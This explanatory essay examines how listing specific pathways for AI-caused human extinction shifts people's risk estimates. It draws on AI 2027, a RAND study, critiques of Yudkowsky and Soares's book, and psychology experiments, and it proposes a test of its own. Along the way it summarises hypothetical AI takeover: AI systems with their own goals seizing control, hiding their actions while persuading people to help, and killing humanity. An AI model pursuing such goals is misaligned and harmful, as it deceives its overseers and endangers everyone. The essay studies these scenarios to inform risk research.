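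The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the second account, a scenario called *AI 2027*, in 2025. Its team said they were highly uncertain and hoped the story would "rhyme with reality". In one ending, companies and governments keep racing to develop AI, and AI systems with goals of their own take control and kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the leading company slows down and people narrowly avoid this outcome.

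Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but specific ones give other people something to dispute and improve. For example, the team had to choose a goal for the AI systems in the story, and Lifland recalls giving the one they chose perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. Any other specific goal would also have been unlikely.

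Lifland also explains why a realistic story needs some strange events. If a very surprising event has a 3% chance of happening each month, the best guess for any single month is that it won't, but the chance of at least one over two years is 52%. A writer who always chose the most likely next step would therefore produce a story that is too normal. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few strange events, but adds that each one gives "more ammo for critics".

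The third account comes from researchers who doubted the danger. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, explains that the team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They then examined whether an AI system could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered disease or climate change, but not whether it would try.

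"On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence", a RAND report, concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors. It could not rule out extinction through disease or extreme heating of the planet, but judged that either would be immensely hard to bring about. An AI system would need to aim for extinction, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and keep operating without human support.

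### Criticism of details and criticism of the claim

Many readers of *AI 2027* focused on the year in its title, and Lifland was surprised by how much attention it received. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, had suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that people treat it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning he saw about a one in five chance of things moving at least that fast. If 2027 passes without a takeover, that will be evidence against the scenario's timing, but much weaker evidence about whether a takeover could happen later.

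Another objection, in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, is that the scenario puts one company more than three months ahead of its competitors, when the leading companies are close together. This may be a good criticism of the scenario, but it doesn't show that the danger is smaller, because a closer race could leave each company less time for safety work.

Lifland accepted some criticisms of the forecasting model behind the scenario, including several from a blogger called titotal, but rejected titotal's broader doubts about the value of such forecasts. Lifland's view also shows how someone can doubt a detail and still accept the wider claim. Lifland considers the outcome "overdetermined" once everyone defers to AI systems with the wrong goals, so it does not depend on the particular weapon in the story. Yet Lifland thinks there is a less than 50% chance that such systems would kill all humans, partly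 because the systems would give up little by keeping people alive.

The reception of Yudkowsky and Soares's book was similarly mixed. In her Asterisk review, *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier disagreed with people who welcomed the book for drawing attention to AI risk, and insisted that "details matter". A reply, *Contra Collier on IABIED*, agreed but preferred reviews that disputed the details without losing sight of the larger argument.

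Other critics challenged the book's larger argument. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complained that the book relies on parables and fiction, and that its theory makes no testable predictions about AI systems weaker than superintelligence. In Lawfare, Jakub Kraus listed three questions the book leaves open: how hard it is to give AI systems the right goals, whether systems with the wrong goals would actually defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. These objections would apply whichever pathway the story described.

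The dispute over RAND's study is closest to the unpacking experiments. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory objected that the researchers gave no reason why an advanced AI system would keep to their three pathways. The Observatory argued that such a system could first gain control over people, which requires far fewer deaths than extinction, and then have as long as it needed to kill everyone. In effect, it accused RAND of neglecting the residual category. One commenter on the reply then asked for a concrete example.

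That request is awkward for anyone who warns about AI. "Any other way" can sound empty without an example, but a specific example gives readers something to find implausible. None of these critics reported an estimate of the total risk both before and after reading the details, so their responses show which parts they dispute but not whether those parts changed their estimates.

### Predictions for a list of pathways

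Suppose people judge how likely AI is to cause human extinction. One list of pathways names an engineered disease, a nuclear war and AI systems that escape human control. Another names AI companions that replace having children, a cult devoted to an AI system, and a failed attempt to control the weather. Both lists end with "or in any other way", and neither gives percentages. All the entries in the table are untested predictions, based on the assumption that readers already think of the pathways on the first list and find those on the second unusual and unlikely.

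| Explanation | Familiar, plausible pathways | Odd, unlikely pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Support theory | Same or higher | Same or higher |
| Narrow interpretation conjecture | Same | Lower |
| Averaging | About the same | Lower |
| A mental search that starts from the examples | Slightly higher | Lower |
| Reading difficulty | Lower, especially for a long list | Depends on whether new ideas outweigh the effort |

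Three of the explanations predict that the odd list would lower the judged risk. The cult could take the place of a likelier pathway, such as an engineered disease, or it could lower the average. It could also make the reader think of cults that faded away, and so of outcomes in which nobody dies.

Which pathways seem atypical depends on the reader. Someone who knows AI catastrophe mainly from films may think first of robot armies and find them unconvincing. For that person, a cyberattack on infrastructure is an atypical example, but it may have more support than the robots it replaces. The narrow interpretation conjecture then predicts that naming it will raise the judged risk, as it did for owls and nightjars. The same list should not change the judgment of a specialist who already thinks of cyberattacks.

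A long list is harder to read, and it may also lead readers to wonder why the writer needed so many reasons. Pulapura, Rohde and colleagues tested this idea in *The lady doth protest too much!* by showing 60 people text-message conversations in which someone mentioned an action, either without explanation or with four good reasons. When the action was trivial, such as ordering takeout, participants took the reasons as a sign that the speaker had expected disapproval, but the reasons made the action seem neither better nor worse.

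When the decision was more serious, such as moving to a new apartment, the reasons did help. Claims about AI extinction are serious and disputed, so readers presumably expect reasons for them. This effect is therefore unlikely to make a list of pathways backfire, although the experiment compared only four reasons with none, and a list of twenty might work differently.

Giving a percentage for each pathway may also lower the judged risk. If a report divides a 20% risk into five pathways of 4% each, some readers may average the figures, as some participants did in the flea experiments, and judge the total risk to be 4%.

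AI catastrophe pathways can overlap, because a single catastrophe could involve both a cyberattack and a nuclear war. Their probabilities can be added only if the pathways are defined so that they don't overlap, for instance by assigning each catastrophe to the event that started it.

### Why detail can also make a catastrophe seem more likely

A list can raise estimates by reminding people of pathways they had overlooked, and a vivid account can make a familiar pathway more convincing. The conjunction fallacy can also raise estimates, because people sometimes judge "A and B" more probable than B alone, although "A and B" can only happen when B does.

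Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested this with forecasts. In April 1982, they asked one group of students in British Columbia for the probability that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983. They asked another group for the probability that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood that year. The geometric mean of the estimates was 2.2% for any such flood and 3.1% for one caused by the earthquake, even though the first question covered every case in the second.

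Professional forecasters made the same mistake. At a conference in Istanbul, one group gave an average probability of 0.14% to a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Another group gave 0.47% to such a suspension together with a Soviet invasion of Poland.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an outcome would be if its cause occurred than to judge how likely both are together. The first probability can be high, and it raises their estimate of the second. The effect is stronger when the two are linked. When asked whether it was more probable that a man had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55, 58% of people chose the second. When the question combined one man's heart attack with an unrelated man's age, only 29% did.

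They also found that mentioning a cause or motive tends to raise a judgment when it explains the outcome well, seems fairly likely in itself, and doesn't come to mind unprompted. In one problem, people ranked the possible conclusions of a police investigation into a businessman. Half ranked "killed one of his employees to prevent him from talking to the police" above the possibility that he was a drug addict. Only 23% did so when the statement gave no motive.

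For AI risk, these conditions suggest that naming a surprising pathway would raise estimates if it is believable and lower them if it is far-fetched. The way the steps are presented may also affect estimates. RAND's four requirements read as obstacles for an AI system to overcome. A novelist could turn the same four into a story in which each step makes the next seem natural. The conjunction fallacy predicts that readers would judge the story more probable than the list, although both describe the same steps.

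Yudkowsky has warned about this effect in *Burdensome Details*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. He describes a forecaster who predicts a war fought with nanotechnology after China breaks an arms control agreement, and asks how the forecaster knows it will be China. One could ask the same about *AI 2027*, in which China steals the leading company's AI model. He advises demanding separate evidence for each detail and remembering that an event is more probable "for any reason" than for one particular reason.

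Tversky and Kahneman warn that relying on scenarios makes outcomes that follow from a series of likely steps seem more likely than equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that many paths lead to extinction, then extinction is the second kind of outcome. Readers of their story about Sable might overestimate the probability of the path it describes and still underestimate the combined probability of all the others.

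### How far should an estimate fall when the examples look weak?

Some of the fall in an estimate may be reasonable. Suppose a reader puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%, with 2 percentage points from three listed pathways and 8 from other pathways. If the reader then learns that none of the three will happen, 98 of the original 100 points remain, of which 8 are catastrophes. The new estimate is 8 / 98, or about 8.2%.

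If the same three pathways had accounted for 8 of the 10 points, ruling them out would leave 2 / 92, or about 2.2%. Much of the disagreement between RAND and the Existential Risk Observatory is about this share. The more of the extinction risk from AI someone attributes to nuclear war, disease and climate change, the more RAND's results should reassure them.

The calculation also assumes that blocking one pathway leaves the relative chances of all other outcomes unchanged. But an AI system pursuing a goal might try another method when the first one fails. Some of the 2 points would then move to other pathways, and the total would fall by less than calculated.

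A reader can have good reason to lower the estimate further, because the choice of examples is itself evidence. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, studied this with a game in which two contestants saw five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, that were hidden from a judge. One contestant wanted the judge to believe that the sticks averaged more than 5 inches, and the other that they averaged less. Each could reveal one stick.

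A 6-inch stick is slightly longer than the 5-inch midpoint, so on its own it favors "longer". But the judge would expect the contestant arguing for "longer" to show a 9-inch stick if they had one. A 6-inch stick therefore suggests that the other sticks are no longer than 6 inches, and that the average may well be below 5.

The 723 participants first said which sticks they expected each contestant to show, then acted as the judge. About two thirds expected contestants to show their strongest stick. When these people saw a weak stick, their average judgment was 34.7, on a scale where 50 was neutral and higher numbers favored the contestant's side. The average was 50.1 among people who did not expect the strongest stick, so the weak evidence did not backfire for them.

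The two groups may also have differed in attention or motivation, since the researchers measured people's expectations rather than assigning them. Even so, the result shows that a drop after weak evidence can come from sensible reasoning about the person who presents it.

The same reasoning can cut the 10% estimate by more than half. Suppose the reader thinks there is an even chance that strong pathways exist. The risk is 18% if they do and 2% if they don't, which averages to 10%. A campaigner who knew of strong pathways would still name only weak ones 20% of the time, and one who knew of none would always name weak ones. After hearing a weak list, the reader should put the chance that strong pathways exist at 0.1 / 0.6, or one in six, which lowers the estimated total risk to about 4.7%. If a computer had picked the examples without regard to their strength, a weak list would give the reader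 no such reason to lower the estimate.

How much weight this argument deserves depends on why the writer chose the examples. People who write a book to persuade the public have reason to use their best material, so a reader who finds it weak can reasonably wonder whether anything better exists.

But writers also choose examples because they are easy to explain. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes such choices in a video about Sable, which simplified or cut parts of the plot to fit into 40 minutes and made Sable more like current AI systems. A writer might also leave out a convincing pathway because describing it would help someone carry it out.

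Yudkowsky and Soares could add that people can't name the strongest pathways, just as a weaker player can't name Stockfish's best move. This is a fair reply if there are independent reasons to think an AI system would be that capable and have harmful goals. Without such reasons, the reply could be used to defend any weak list, which is close to the complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*.

Readers can show the same drop without reasoning about the writer if they neglect other possibilities, which is how Fernbach and colleagues explained the weak evidence effect. New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) described a study of that effect in which some people received weak evidence for a Republican election win, such as a newspaper endorsement. They rated the chance of a win at 56.3 out of 100 on average, while people who didn't receive the evidence rated it at 64.8. A separate group agreed that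 the evidence favored the Republicans. Barnett and colleagues accept that both processes may operate, so we can't tell from a drop alone whether a reader was biased.

### A direct test

An experiment could separate these possibilities by asking three groups for the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, "as opposed to AI not causing human extinction in any way". The first group would read only this question. The second would also read a list of typical pathways, and the third a list of atypical pathways with low support. Both lists would end with "or in any other way".

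Before the experiment, a separate group from the same population would rate how typical and how likely each pathway seems. The researchers would need several lists of each kind, matched for length and for how similar their items are to one another, because one strange item could otherwise produce the whole result. They would not give a percentage for any pathway.

To test whether people draw inferences from the writer's choice of examples, half of each list group would imagine that a computer had drawn the examples at random. The other half would imagine that a campaigner had chosen the most persuasive ones. After giving their estimates, participants would write down the pathways they had considered and say whether a catastrophe of a kind not on the list would have counted. They would also say whether they expected a campaigner to name the strongest pathways first.

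| Result | Most natural explanation |
|---|---|
| Only atypical lists lower estimates, whoever chose the examples | Replacement, averaging or a search from a poor starting point |
| Atypical lists lower estimates mainly when a campaigner chose them | Inference about the campaigner |
| Both kinds of list lower estimates | Reading difficulty |
| Both kinds of list raise estimates | Reminding or greater salience |
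| The drop occurs only among people who thought other catastrophes did not count | Misreading the question |

The experiment would need a large sample because people's estimates of AI risk vary so much. If the standard deviation is 25 percentage points, detecting a 5-point difference between two groups with 80% probability takes about 400 people per group, or 2,000 for one packed group and four list groups. The researchers should also compare the full distribution of answers in each group, since a minority of participants could account for the whole drop.

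At the end of the experiment, researchers could show participants the question without the list and explain that both versions cover the same event. Tversky and Kahneman call an error a "fallacy" only if most people who make it would accept, after a suitable explanation, that they had reasoned incorrectly. A participant who had forgotten about engineered diseases while thinking about cults would probably want to change their answer, but one who had concluded that the campaigner knew of nothing worse than a cult could reasonably keep it.
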